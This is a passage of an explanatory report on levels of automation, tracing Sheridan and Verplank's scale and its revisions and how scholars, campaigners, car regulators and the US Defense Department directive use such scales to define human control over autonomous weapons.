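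### Ten ways to make one decision

Engineers had long divided work between people and machines by asking which did each task better. In 1951, Paul Fitts published a well-known list that credited people with improvisation and judgment, and machines with speed and smooth, precise force. In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan recalls that he and Verplank proposed their levels to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

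The levels rank ways of making "a single elemental decisive step" (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). The table lists paraphrases of them beside a later version from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

| Level | 1978 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human does the whole job up to the point of having the machine carry it out | The computer gives no help, and the human makes every decision and takes every action |
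| 2 | The computer works out the options | The computer offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the human need not follow | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the human may or may not do it | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 (consent level) | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves | The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
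| 6 (veto level) | The computer selects an action and informs the human in plenty of time to stop it | The computer gives the human a restricted time to veto the action, then carries it out |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did | The computer acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the human asks | The computer acts and informs the human only if asked |
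| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to report | The computer acts and decides whether to inform the human |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all and, if it does, whether to report | The computer decides everything and ignores the human |

The human's part in the decision shrinks from level 1 to level 6. At first the person has to think of the options, then only choose among them, then only accept or reject one. At the consent level the computer also carries out the action, but only after the person approves it, while at the veto level it acts unless the person objects.

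From level 7 upwards the human cannot prevent the action, and the levels differ mainly in what the human learns afterwards. Level 10 in the 1978 version is a partial exception because the computer also decides whether the job needs doing. Levels 7 and 10 differ little for someone in the target area, but a commander who gets a report that a weapon has hit the wrong vehicle can switch it off before it hits another, and an investigator needs some record of what happened.

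More reporting isn't always better, though. A 2020 presentation at GSAW, a workshop on the ground systems that control spacecraft, adapts a list of common design advice from a 2002 book by Sheridan. One item advises giving operators information about everything they should want to know, and the presentation comments that this will surely overwhelm them.

At level 1 in the 1978 version, a machine still carries out the human's decision, as it must when the human is on a ship and the nut is on the seabed. PetroWiki, an oil-industry reference site, includes the machine's role, but the GSAW presentation labels level 1 "no automation". Under the 1978 definition, a drone crew that finds a target, chooses it and fires can be at level 1 even though computers fly the aircraft and guide the missile.

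### From plenty of time to restricted time

The most important change between the two versions is at level 6. The 1978 version required the computer to inform the human "in plenty of time to stop it", while the 2000 version required it only to allow "a restricted time to veto". Sheridan had already made this change in his 1992 book *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control*.

The 1978 wording of level 6 is stricter than the later one. If a gun gives three seconds' warning before it fires, and that is too short for anyone to check the target, the gun does not qualify for level 6 under the 1978 wording. It is closer to level 7 with a warning added. The later wording puts the same gun at level 6, because three seconds is a restricted time. A treaty that prohibited everything above level 6 would therefore permit more weapons if its drafters used the later wording.

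Neither version specifies how many seconds are enough. This hardly mattered for the undersea arm, because the operator could usually stop it and think. Writers on autonomous weapons have adopted the later wording. For example, Sharkey's five-level scale in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* includes a "restricted time to veto".

Smaller changes can also cause confusion. A computer that recommends one option from a list is at level 3 in the 1978 version but level 4 in the 2000 version, where level 3 means offering a shortlist. A rule that refers to levels by number would need to specify the version.

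### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman and colleagues made a larger change by applying levels to more than the final decision. They divided a task into four stages, which resemble the loop's observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In their model, a designer can automate each stage to a low or high degree.

The first stage is **acquiring information**. On a ship, an operator might point the radar by hand, or a computer might sweep the sky and highlight certain contacts while leaving the others on the screen. A highly automated system shows only the contacts that pass its tests, so the operator cannot notice when it has discarded the wrong one.

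The second is **analysing information**. The computer may predict where a contact is going by extending its track, or combine speed, height and radio signals into a single label such as "hostile".

The third stage is **selecting a decision**, for example whether to fire the gun, launch decoys or wait. The ten levels in the 2000 paper belong to this stage. MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* reproduces the table under its original title, "Levels of Automation of Decision and Action Selection". The 2000 paper has no equally detailed scale for the other three stages.

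The fourth is **acting**. An operator can aim and fire the gun by hand, or a computer can aim it, fire it and stop when the target is destroyed.

A weapon then has four levels, one for each stage. Parasuraman and colleagues give the example of THAAD, a US system for intercepting ballistic missiles. It has fairly high automation in the first three stages and low automation in the fourth, because a human keeps complete control over carrying out the action. Firlej and Taeihagh likewise argue that a ranking of autonomy should reflect how it varies between stages of the loop.

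The profile helps explain how an operator shot down the friendly jet described in the previous section. A person made the final decision, but the computer had acquired and analysed the information. A rule requiring consent at the third stage would not have changed the result. The rule would also have had to cover the first two stages, for example by requiring a way for the operator to see the evidence behind the recommendation.

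### A missile approaches a ship

A hypothetical engagement makes the levels easier to compare. A frigate's radar detects a missile 15 kilometres away, flying straight at the ship at 300 metres per second. It will hit in 50 seconds. The ship's gun is useful only within 1.5 kilometres, so it needs to open fire about 45 seconds after detection. If a computer takes 15 seconds to analyse the contact, a human has 30 seconds left.

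At **Level 1**, the computer gives no advice. The operator has 45 seconds to see a contact on the radar, work out its course, decide that it is a missile, choose the gun over decoys and fire.

At level 4, the display recommends the gun after 15 seconds. The operator has 30 seconds to accept the recommendation or do something else, and has to fire the gun personally.

**Level 5.** The display shows the same recommendation with a request for approval. If the operator approves, the computer opens fire when the missile comes within range. If nobody responds, the gun does not fire.

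**Level 6.** The computer announces that it will fire in 30 seconds. The operator can cancel, but if nobody responds, the gun fires.

**Level 7.** The computer opens fire without asking or offering a veto, and then reports the engagement on the display.

At **level 10**, the computer decides whether to engage and acts on that decision without consulting or informing anyone. A ship's crew would still notice a gun firing thousands of rounds a minute, but if a munition is 200 kilometres away, the crew that launched it might never learn what it hit.

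Levels 4 and 5 are almost the same for a computer-aimed gun, because firing it and approving a shot each take one press of a button. Phalanx in manual mode could therefore reasonably go at either level. The two levels are far apart for a mechanical arm, because the operator has to guide it through the whole task at level 4 but only has to give a single approval at level 5.

Levels 5 and 6 also look alike, since the operator has the same information and the same 30 seconds. An attentive operator who judges correctly will get the same result at either level. The levels differ in what happens when the operator does nothing.

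Suppose the operator spends the 30 seconds dealing with a fire alarm. At level 5 the missile hits the frigate, and at level 6 the gun shoots the missile down. If the contact is really a friendly aircraft that the computer has mistaken for a missile, the aircraft survives at level 5, but the gun destroys it at level 6.

The choice between consent and veto depends partly on which mistake is worse and how often each is likely to happen. A navy has good reason to prefer the veto level on the open sea when it expects missiles and has kept friendly aircraft away. The same reasoning favours the consent level over a town, because killing a civilian is irreversible and the operator can often attack a missed target later. This assumes that the operator would use the time to check the target at either level.

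### Where the loop fits

The loop terms from the first section correspond roughly to three parts of the scale.

| Position | Levels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | 1 to 5 | Phalanx in manual mode |
| On the loop | 6 | Phalanx in automatic mode, if the crew has time to stop it |
| Out of the loop | 7 to 10 | A fire-and-forget Harpy after launch |

"In the loop" covers half the scale, including both a person who finds and identifies a target without help and one who approves whatever the computer proposes. Decision-support systems usually fall at levels 2 to 4.

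The boundary between levels 6 and 7 is less clear than it looks in the table. If the operator of a Phalanx in automatic mode sees the contact coming and has time to override the gun, this works like a veto, but an operator who notices only when the gun fires can only limit the damage. In the late 1990s, the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki and colleagues proposed a level 6.5, at which the computer tells the human what it is about to do and then does it, with no chance of a veto. Level 6 with a very short veto window is much the same in practice.

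Manufacturers' descriptions often don't specify the level of automation. IAI says operators of the Mini Harpy keep control "up to the last moment", which would be true at level 5, where the munition waits for approval, and at level 6, where it attacks unless someone stops it. To determine the level, a buyer or a treaty inspector would have to ask what the munition does if it receives no signal from the operator.

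The level also depends on which decision is being rated, since the scale applies to one step at a time. When the commander in the earlier example sends loitering munitions against a province's radars, the decision to launch may be level 1, because the commander made it without a computer's help. The decision to strike a particular radar is level 7 or higher. The weapon therefore has no single level until someone settles what counts as one attack.

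### What the levels were for

Sheridan and Verplank used the ten levels to describe the possible arrangements between full human control and full automation. They did not claim that a given level was safe, or that a person at that level was in control in any moral or legal sense. Critics complained that the levels gave designers no guidance on how to use them. Sheridan replies in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the original paper was never meant to give any.

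In their 2000 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. The designer first proposes a level for each stage and considers how it would affect the people who use the system, including their workload, awareness and skills. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. Designers therefore have to work out the level for each system, and it may change with the setting.

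They also accept high automation where people cannot react in time. Their example is a nuclear reactor that lowers its control rods automatically in an emergency. Missile defence has the same time pressure, but firing a gun unnecessarily may kill the crew of a friendly aircraft, whereas an unnecessary reactor shutdown costs money.

The US road safety regulator already uses levels of driving automation as its standard categories for cars. The levels, defined by the engineering standards body SAE International, run from 0 (no automation) to 5. SAE says they are "not a specification" and impose no requirements. *Unsafe At Any Level*, a viewpoint in Communications of the ACM, quotes Sheridan's 2018 remark that levels of automation were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". He gave the regulator's categories as a key example of levels that do not suit their context.

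At level 3 of SAE's scale of driving automation, the car drives itself within certain limits, and the driver has no driving task but must take over in good time when the car requests it. In *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2018) proved that this definition is incomplete and that the scale lacks at least one important level. A scale that is good enough for discussion may therefore have gaps that matter once a regulator relies on it.

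### Military ladders

The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) observes that other industries have also built scales for their own equipment. Two military scales treat the human's role quite differently.

British defence researchers devised PACT (Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks) for a computer assistant in the cockpit of a combat aircraft. It has six levels, from 0, where the pilot does everything, to 5, where the computer acts automatically but the pilot can still interrupt. At level 3 the computer acts if the pilot authorises it, and at level 4 it acts unless the pilot revokes the action. These match Sheridan and Verplank's consent and veto levels. PACT has no level at which the computer acts without telling the pilot, which makes sense when the pilot is in the aircraft. The pilot can also set a different level for each task, for instance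 letting the computer release decoys automatically but requiring human authorisation for every weapon release.

ALFUS, or Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, came from a working group that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology led from 2003, with members from the armed forces and industry. It rates an unmanned vehicle on the complexity of its missions, the difficulty of its surroundings and its independence from humans. A vehicle can get a higher overall rating for crossing rougher ground, even if the same person still approves its shots. Only the independence rating would be of much use in a rule about human control, and even that covers the vehicle's whole mission, including driving and navigation as well as any decision to fire.

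## How have the levels been turned into a legal threshold for weapons?

A drafter turns a design scale into a rule by choosing a task, choosing a level for that task, and forbidding anything above that level. For weapons, the task is usually selecting and engaging a target. A treaty might ban the use of weapons that select or engage targets above the consent level. A crew could then use Phalanx in manual mode but not in automatic mode, and nobody could launch a fire-and-forget Harpy. A drone could still fly itself at level 10, because the rule would not cover navigation.

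The drafter must also decide whether the rule applies to the weapon or to its use. A ban on weapons that can exceed the consent level would remove Phalanx from every ship, since the gun has an automatic mode. If the rule banned only the use of that mode, the guns would stay in place and compliance would depend on crews not switching it on.

Justifying the choice of level is harder. Sheridan and Verplank gave no reason to stop at one level rather than another, so people who want a threshold have had to find one elsewhere. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist, found his in the psychology of people who work with computers. Amoroso and Tamburrini, a lawyer and a philosopher, began by asking what human control is supposed to achieve.

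### Sharkey's five levels

Sharkey submitted his guidelines to the GGE in April 2018 as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. In *Staying in the loop* (2016), he had proposed ranking weapons by how people supervise them instead of by how autonomous they are, partly to make it easier to see who is responsible. The table sets his five levels beside their nearest equivalents on the 2000 version of the ten-level scale.

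| Sharkey's level | Ten-level scale | His verdict in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | 1 | The ideal |
| 2. A program lists targets and a human chooses which to attack | 2 and 3 | Could be acceptable, if the human deliberates |
| 3. A program selects the target and a human must approve the attack | 4 and 5 (consent) | Unacceptable |
| 4. A program selects the target and a human has a restricted time to veto | 6 (veto) | Unacceptable |
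| 5. A program selects the target and attacks without human involvement | 7 to 10 | Unacceptable |

Sharkey's levels match the ten-level scale only loosely in places. The ten-level scale separates cases where the human carries out the computer's suggestion from cases where the computer does, but both fit Sharkey's level 3 because the program has picked the target. Sharkey also does not distinguish among levels 7 to 10 of the ten-level scale.

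Sharkey bases his verdicts on a distinction between automatic and deliberate thinking. Automatic thinking is quick and effortless, as in riding a bicycle. Deliberate thinking is slow and takes attention and memory, so stress or hurry easily disrupts it. Sharkey argues that judging a target requires deliberation, because automatic thinking jumps to a conclusion from whatever evidence is in view. Someone who sees people loading muckrakes onto a truck may mistake them for fighters loading rifles. A man firing a gun may look like an enemy until the observer notices a wolf hunting the man's goats.

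Level 1 therefore requires the commander or operator to understand the situation in the target area at the time of the specific attack and to be able to notice and respond to changes since planning. They must actively think the attack through, with enough time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what else the attack might hit. They also need a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly. Sharkey treats these conditions as necessary for meaningful human control in general, so a drone crew that finds its own target can still lack such control if it is rushed or has poor information about the target area.

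Level 2 is acceptable only if the person choosing from the list deliberates in the same way. Sharkey and Brehm (2014), in *Losing control of our humanity*, add that this person must be able to judge whether any listed target is lawful and which attack would harm the fewest civilians. Sharkey worries most about ranked lists, because a hurried operator will tend to take the top entry.

He rejects level 3 because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. At level 4, the time limit on the operator's veto makes this bias worse. IHL also requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian when there is doubt, and he objects that a veto reverses this presumption because the attack goes ahead if the operator hesitates. At level 5, the weapon performs the critical functions by itself, which is what he set out to prevent.

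### Choosing, consenting and vetoing

Few people object to a human who finds and studies a target before attacking it, and campaigners agree on rejecting weapons that nobody can stop. People disagree about the three arrangements in between, in which a program proposes several targets, proposes one, or attacks unless someone objects.

Sharkey has changed his view of consent more than once. In February 2014, he and Brehm called it unacceptable. At an ICRC expert meeting that March, he said it could be acceptable given adequate time for deliberation. By 2018, he was again calling it unacceptable. The March position seems more consistent with his reasoning. If the problem with consent is that people approve targets without thinking, enough time and information might solve it, as he accepts they can when people choose from a list of targets.

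The difference between choosing and consenting is also slight. Suppose a program finds six vehicles that might be rocket launchers. If it displays all six with the most likely at the top, the operator is choosing. If it displays only the most likely, the operator is consenting. An operator who always takes the top entry does the same thing in both cases. A manufacturer could turn a forbidden system into a permitted one by adding a few implausible targets to the screen. Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems* (2018), a report on a campaign event during the Geneva talks, says that Sharkey conceded part of this when he said that people who see a list tend to believe one of the options must be right.

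A threshold at this point has one practical merit, since an inspector can see how many targets a screen displays but not whether anyone is deliberating. However, it would cover far more than autonomous weapons. A decision-support system that recommends a single target for an officer to approve is at Sharkey's level 3, even if a pilot then flies out and drops the bomb.

The presumption of civilian status provides a firmer basis for the line between consenting and vetoing, but it matters only if the target might be a civilian, so it gives no reason to hold fire on an anti-ship missile. Sharkey seemed to accept this at the 2014 meeting, where he wrote in a footnote to his summary that Phalanx and similar defences "may be acceptable when used against military objects". His reasons were that they repeat a small set of programmed actions, operate in uncluttered places with little risk to civilians,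 and have people watching who can shut them down. The 2018 guidelines contain no such exception.

### A strict default with exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *Filling the Empty Box*, argue that most definitions of meaningful human control fail because they apply one formula to every weapon. They consider the Dutch government's formula, under which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack, too permissive. Control at the planning stage may be enough for *deliberate targeting*, where planners already know that a target exists and where it is. It works badly for *dynamic targeting*, where the weapon looks for targets of opportunity and civilians may have arrived since the planning. A uniformly strict formula, they argue, would ban defences whose lawfulness nobody has disputed, such as Phalanx, Iron Dome (an Israeli system that intercepts rockets) and MANTIS (a German system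 that protects bases from shells and rockets).

They would instead let the required level vary, provided that human control always serves three functions. Each comes from one of the arguments for control described earlier.

As a *fail-safe*, a person must be able to prevent a malfunction from causing an attack on civilians or excessive harm. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that machines make different mistakes from people. In tests, image-recognition software has mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A weapon that made fewer errors than soldiers overall might still make some that any soldier would have caught. This partly answers the objection that the case for control weakens as machines improve, but a person who can correct a machine's mistakes can also overrule it when it is right.

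Control must also secure *accountability*, meaning that a court could hold someone criminally responsible if the weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that making the state pay for the damage would not close the responsibility gap, because compensation repairs a loss without condemning and punishing the wrong as criminal law does.

The last function is *moral agency*. A being capable of moral judgment must make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. The philosopher Susanne Burri has objected that a weapon following its program is no more disrespectful to its victim than a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that her argument reduces the decision to checking whether the target is legitimate. A soldier also has to weigh the value of the life at stake, and may spare someone the law would allow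 them to kill.

*What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, a report by Amoroso and Tamburrini for Sharkey's committee, turns the functions into a rule. It uses Sharkey's five levels with small changes. The most important is at level 4, where the human can override the program's choices and abort the attack, instead of having a "restricted time to veto". This seems to include an operator who can only break off an engagement that has already begun.

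By default, a human must find the target or choose it from a list. A lower level of control is lawful only if states have agreed on an exception for that type of weapon and use. Each exception is an if-then rule. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part gives the level of control.

An operator's consent could be enough for deliberate targeting, because people have already picked the target and the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. It could also be enough for attacks on people or crewed vehicles in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert. One example is a South Korean sentry gun in the demilitarised zone, where a person would check whether an intruder was wounded or surrendering before letting the gun fire.

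A human veto could be enough for weapons that are purely defensive and, in the 2021 version of the proposal, fire only at objects. Loitering, swarming and learned behaviour make a weapon harder to predict, which is a reason to apply the default instead. The proposal rules out weapons that nobody can stop, unless the area and time are so limited that the choice of target can still be traced to a human.

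Besides operating at a permitted level, a weapon must give its operators information they can understand, including why it suggests or plans an attack. In 2019 Amoroso and Tamburrini judged that deep neural networks mostly could not provide this information, and that weapons without it are incompatible with meaningful human control. Taken literally, that would have excluded many weapons with learned target recognition, even if a person approved every shot.

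### A ship's gun and a loitering munition

If a frigate's captain expects missiles in the open sea and turns on the ship's close-in gun, the gun qualifies for the veto level, as long as states have agreed to the exception. It qualifies because it only defends the ship and follows fixed rules, the missiles have nobody aboard, and no civilians are nearby.

The three functions are still fulfilled, though the fail-safe is weak because the operator has so little time. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that some defences work faster than people can follow. They suggest a display that colours each incoming object by how closely it resembles a known projectile, so that unusual objects stand out. Accountability rests with the captain, who activated the gun in conditions she understood. If the gun fires only at missiles, it makes no decision about a human life.

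That last condition is hard to meet because Phalanx also engages aircraft. A crewed aircraft over the high seas falls under the exception that requires consent. If the gun can't reliably tell a missile from a jet, the crew would have to use manual mode whenever a jet might appear, or keep friendly aircraft out of the area and still risk killing an enemy pilot without human approval. Near a busy airport, civilians are also present, so the default applies.

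Suppose an army wants to send a loitering munition over a city to destroy mobile radars. The weapon is used to attack, so it does not qualify for the veto level. Consent is allowed for deliberate targeting and in places without civilians. Neither exception applies here, because nobody knows yet where the radars are and the target area is a city. Loitering also counts against any new exception. A human therefore has to find each radar or choose it from a list.

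A fire-and-forget Harpy clearly fails the threshold. So does a munition whose operator can abort the dive at any time, as IAI says the Mini Harpy's can, and even one that waits for approval before it strikes.

### What each proposal would ban

| Case | Sharkey's level | Acceptable to Sharkey in 2018? | Acceptable to Amoroso and Tamburrini? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone crew finds a target, studies it and fires | 1 | Yes | Yes |
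| Software lists targets and an officer chooses one | 2 | With time to deliberate | Yes |
| A program picks a bunker from a planned target list and an operator confirms the strike | 3 | No | If states agree |
| A sentry gun asks before firing at an intruder, with no civilians nearby | 3 | No | If states agree |
| A loitering munition over a city asks before striking | 3 | No | No |
| Phalanx in manual mode, against a missile at sea | 3 | No | If states agree |
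| Phalanx in automatic mode, against a missile at sea | 4 | No | If states agree |
| A Brimstone missile searches a box for vehicles | 5 | No | No |
| A Harpy searches a city for radars | 5 | No | No |

Read literally, Sharkey's 2018 guidelines would ban the automatic modes of Phalanx, Iron Dome and MANTIS. They would also ban Phalanx in manual mode, because the computer picks the contact and recommends firing. Navies are unlikely to accept a rule that requires a sailor to deliberate about a missile that will hit in under a minute. If the 2014 footnote is added, the ban would apply mainly to loitering munitions, missiles that search for their own targets, and systems that ask a human to approve a single target.

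Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow the defences but ban the fire-and-forget Harpy, along with Brimstone when it searches a "kill box" that an operator has drawn. They call Brimstone a borderline case, since it cannot loiter and nobody would fire one into a box without good reason to expect a target there. They also note that an earlier version, which could only find targets by itself, broke the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently requested a laser-guided mode so that a person could select the target. The request shows that the air force found the autonomous mode unacceptable in that campaign, but not that it thought the mode unlawful, and the newer missile kept that mode.

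Amoroso and Tamburrini assign level 1 to several missiles fired together at "that specific line of enemy tanks", although the missiles may divide the tanks among themselves, which looks like level 5. Their reason is that the order was so precise that the choice of targets clearly belongs to whoever gave it. That seems reasonable, but it makes the level depend on how narrowly the commander described the target, and they don't say how large a group of tanks can get before the choice of targets passes to the missiles. The same problem arises in deciding how much one attack can include.

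The table allows exceptions only "if states agree". Until states approve an exception, the default applies, and Phalanx in automatic mode would be as unlawful as Harpy. Amoroso and Tamburrini chose this rule deliberately and contrast it with the ICRC's 2021 proposal, which would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and allow others under constraints that include human supervision. An unforeseen kind of weapon would probably be lawful under the ICRC's approach until states restricted it, and unlawful under Amoroso and Tamburrini's until states permitted it. Their stricter default protects against such surprises, but countries that own missile defences would have little reason to join a treaty before it listed those systems as exceptions. If exceptions needed consensus, as decisions in Geneva do, a single state could block one.

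### Does any law cite the scale?

No adopted law, military directive or treaty is known to limit weapons by a numbered level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale or on Sharkey's shorter one. The known attempts to set such a limit are proposals by scholars and campaigners. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has the closest wording. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but these levels are not steps on a scale. Firlej and Taeihagh point out that some military rules, such as rules of engagement, are classified and may describe operators' tasks in more detail. A numbered limit could exist in those rules without outsiders knowing.

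Recent writing also indicates that an agreed scale does not yet exist. Devitt observes that there is no universally accepted standard or benchmark for deciding whether a weapon is fully autonomous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommended in 2024 that a consensus be reached on levels of autonomy for these weapons.

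### Why the levels worked for cars

Regulators of road vehicles, by contrast, have adopted levels of automation. In guidance issued in September 2016, the US Department of Transportation told manufacturers to use SAE's definitions to determine each vehicle's level, according to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. The road safety regulator would review the result and tell the manufacturer if it disagreed. California has also written the levels into binding rules. Under an amendment that its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explained in 2018, companies testing cars without a driver must certify that the cars meet level 4 or 5 (California DMV, 2018). A 2021 state law then added a reference to the SAE standard to the legal definition of an autonomous vehicle, according to California DMV's *Update Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2022).

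*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) treats the SAE levels of driving automation as proof that regulation can be based on such scales. It can, but only under conditions that mostly don't hold for weapons.

SAE's levels describe who performs a single, well-defined task, the "dynamic driving task", which is roughly the steering, braking and watching the road that every driver does. Weapons perform tasks as different as finding a submarine, stopping a rocket and picking out a fighter in a crowd. SAE's levels also apply within an "operational design domain", the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the feature, such as motorways in dry weather. The California DMV includes this domain in its definition of an automated driving feature. Amoroso and Tamburrini's "where" conditions would serve a similar purpose for weapons, but an enemy, unlike most other drivers, has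 good reason to push the system outside its domain.

SAE also publishes the definitions of the car levels and revised them in 2021 with the International Organization for Standardization (Butcher, 2021, *SAE refines AD and ADAS level definitions*). The California DMV can therefore incorporate a particular dated edition into its rules. Nobody maintains the ten Sheridan–Verplank levels, so a treaty would have no official edition to cite.

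Levels are also easier to enforce for cars than for weapons. A company needs a permit to test on public roads, so it has a reason to state its car's level, and a regulator can refuse the permit. Armed forces test in secret and review their own weapons. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) also notes that existing scales rate a system as designed. This suits a permit for a car better than a rule about a gun with several modes.

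California's rules also use the levels differently, to sort vehicles into categories with different requirements. They set a minimum level for driverless testing, since a level 3 car still needs someone to take over, whereas a weapons threshold would set a maximum. Firlej and Taeihagh found that the US transport department no longer assumed a need for human control and supported the move to full automation, so manufacturers had little to fear from reporting a high level. A state that reported a level above the maximum would be admitting that its weapon was illegal.

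## What do national military policies ask of the human?

A military can set a threshold for its own weapons without a treaty. The most detailed public example is probably Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. Paul Scharre, who later worked with Horowitz on conditions for meaningful human control, led the group that drafted the original. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) describes the revision as the directive's first major update. But Horowitz, who by 2023 ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

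On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Department of Defense to update its policy again. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the department 90 days and requires a review every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version seems to have become public by early December, so the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) remains the latest public text.

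US Senator Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and allies if it sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The department is working to short deadlines and wants a new command for unmanned weapons to start operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026).

### Which weapons count as autonomous?

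The directive uses the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system and classifies weapons by whether an operator has selected the target. An *operator-supervised* weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its computer may do everything else, including finding and identifying targets, pointing them out to the operator and timing the shot.

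A specific target group is a discrete set, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a type of target, such as a model of tank. A commander who sends loitering munitions after every radar in a province has chosen a type, so the munitions are autonomous. If several missiles divide up one known line of tanks, they are semi-autonomous. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat this case similarly. The distinction partly settles how much a single human decision can cover, but the directive sets no maximum size for a group.

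Fire-and-forget missiles can be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how they are used. They are semi-autonomous if tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only the selected targets when it switches on. A missile that searches for vehicles could therefore be semi-autonomous when a crew fires it at a column they have located, and autonomous when they fire it into an area where vehicles might appear. Just Security pointed out in July 2026 that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous.

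The table matches the directive's categories to the ten levels. The examples are placed by inference from the definitions, and Harpy and Mini Harpy are classified as if the United States were buying them.

| Category | Nearest levels | Example | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | 1 to 5 | A missile fired at a chosen aircraft | Ordinary process |
| Operator-supervised, defending against objects | 6 | Phalanx on a crewed ship | Ordinary process |
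| Operator-supervised, attacking | 6 | A Mini Harpy that strikes unless someone stops it | Senior review |
| Autonomous without supervision | 7 to 10 | A fire-and-forget Harpy | Senior review |

The match at level 6 is only approximate. In Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 wording, the human has plenty of time to stop the action, but the directive's supervisor may step in after the weapon has begun firing, as long as the damage is still acceptable.

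The directive distinguishes between consent and veto, but moving a weapon from consent to veto requires a review at most. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. Even a Harpy that nobody can recall after launch could be lawful and approved.

The directive does not apply to mines, which the ICRC regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons, or to systems that are not weapons. Decision-support software seems to fall into the second group, even if an officer approves everything it proposes. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

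### Judgment without control, and control without judgment

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this does not require manual control or a human in the loop. A person has to assess the surroundings and decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which can then operate by itself.

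The United States defended its preference for "judgment" over "control" in a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks. It argued that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon but exercise little judgment, approving its recommendations by reflex. People can also exercise a great deal of judgment over a weapon they don't control by hand, as when a commander spends a day studying an area, the weapon's test results and the likely movements of civilians before launching a munition that nobody can steer afterwards. The United States also argued that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation.

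This argument shows that control is not enough, but it does not show that judgment can replace control. Campaigners agree with the first point, which is the same complaint as the one about the person who fires whenever a light bulb comes on. The second point is weaker because the facts may change after the judgment is made, as they may after a Harpy launch, and a new judgment can make a difference only if there is some means of control.

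The directive partly reflects this by including a requirement for control, although its drafters preferred another term. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator.

Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control by an operator from control by design, in which people decide beforehand what a weapon can do through its software, limits and testing. Most of the directive's requirements are of the second kind. Even the rules about the operator mostly concern preparation. They require an understandable display, training that covers the weapon's limitations, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

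Control by design has the advantage that engineers can test a geographical limit many times before a war, whereas nobody can be sure how a tired operator will react during one. But it works only for situations the designers anticipated, and the enemy will look for others. The directive also accepts some failures. It defines minimising them as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which leaves open how many are acceptable.

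### The senior review and the ways around it

Unless an autonomous weapon is exempt, three senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before troops use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

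In the first round, the officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target. They also look at the test plans and a preliminary legal review. By the second round they need evidence, such as a demonstration that engineers can quickly reprogram the system if it behaves in unintended ways, and results from realistic tests that include enemy countermeasures.

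A modified weapon has to go through the process again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. If developers retrain a weapon's software every few weeks, how often it has to repeat the process depends on what counts as a substantial difference.

Four groups of weapons are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode
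- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks by objects
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against objects
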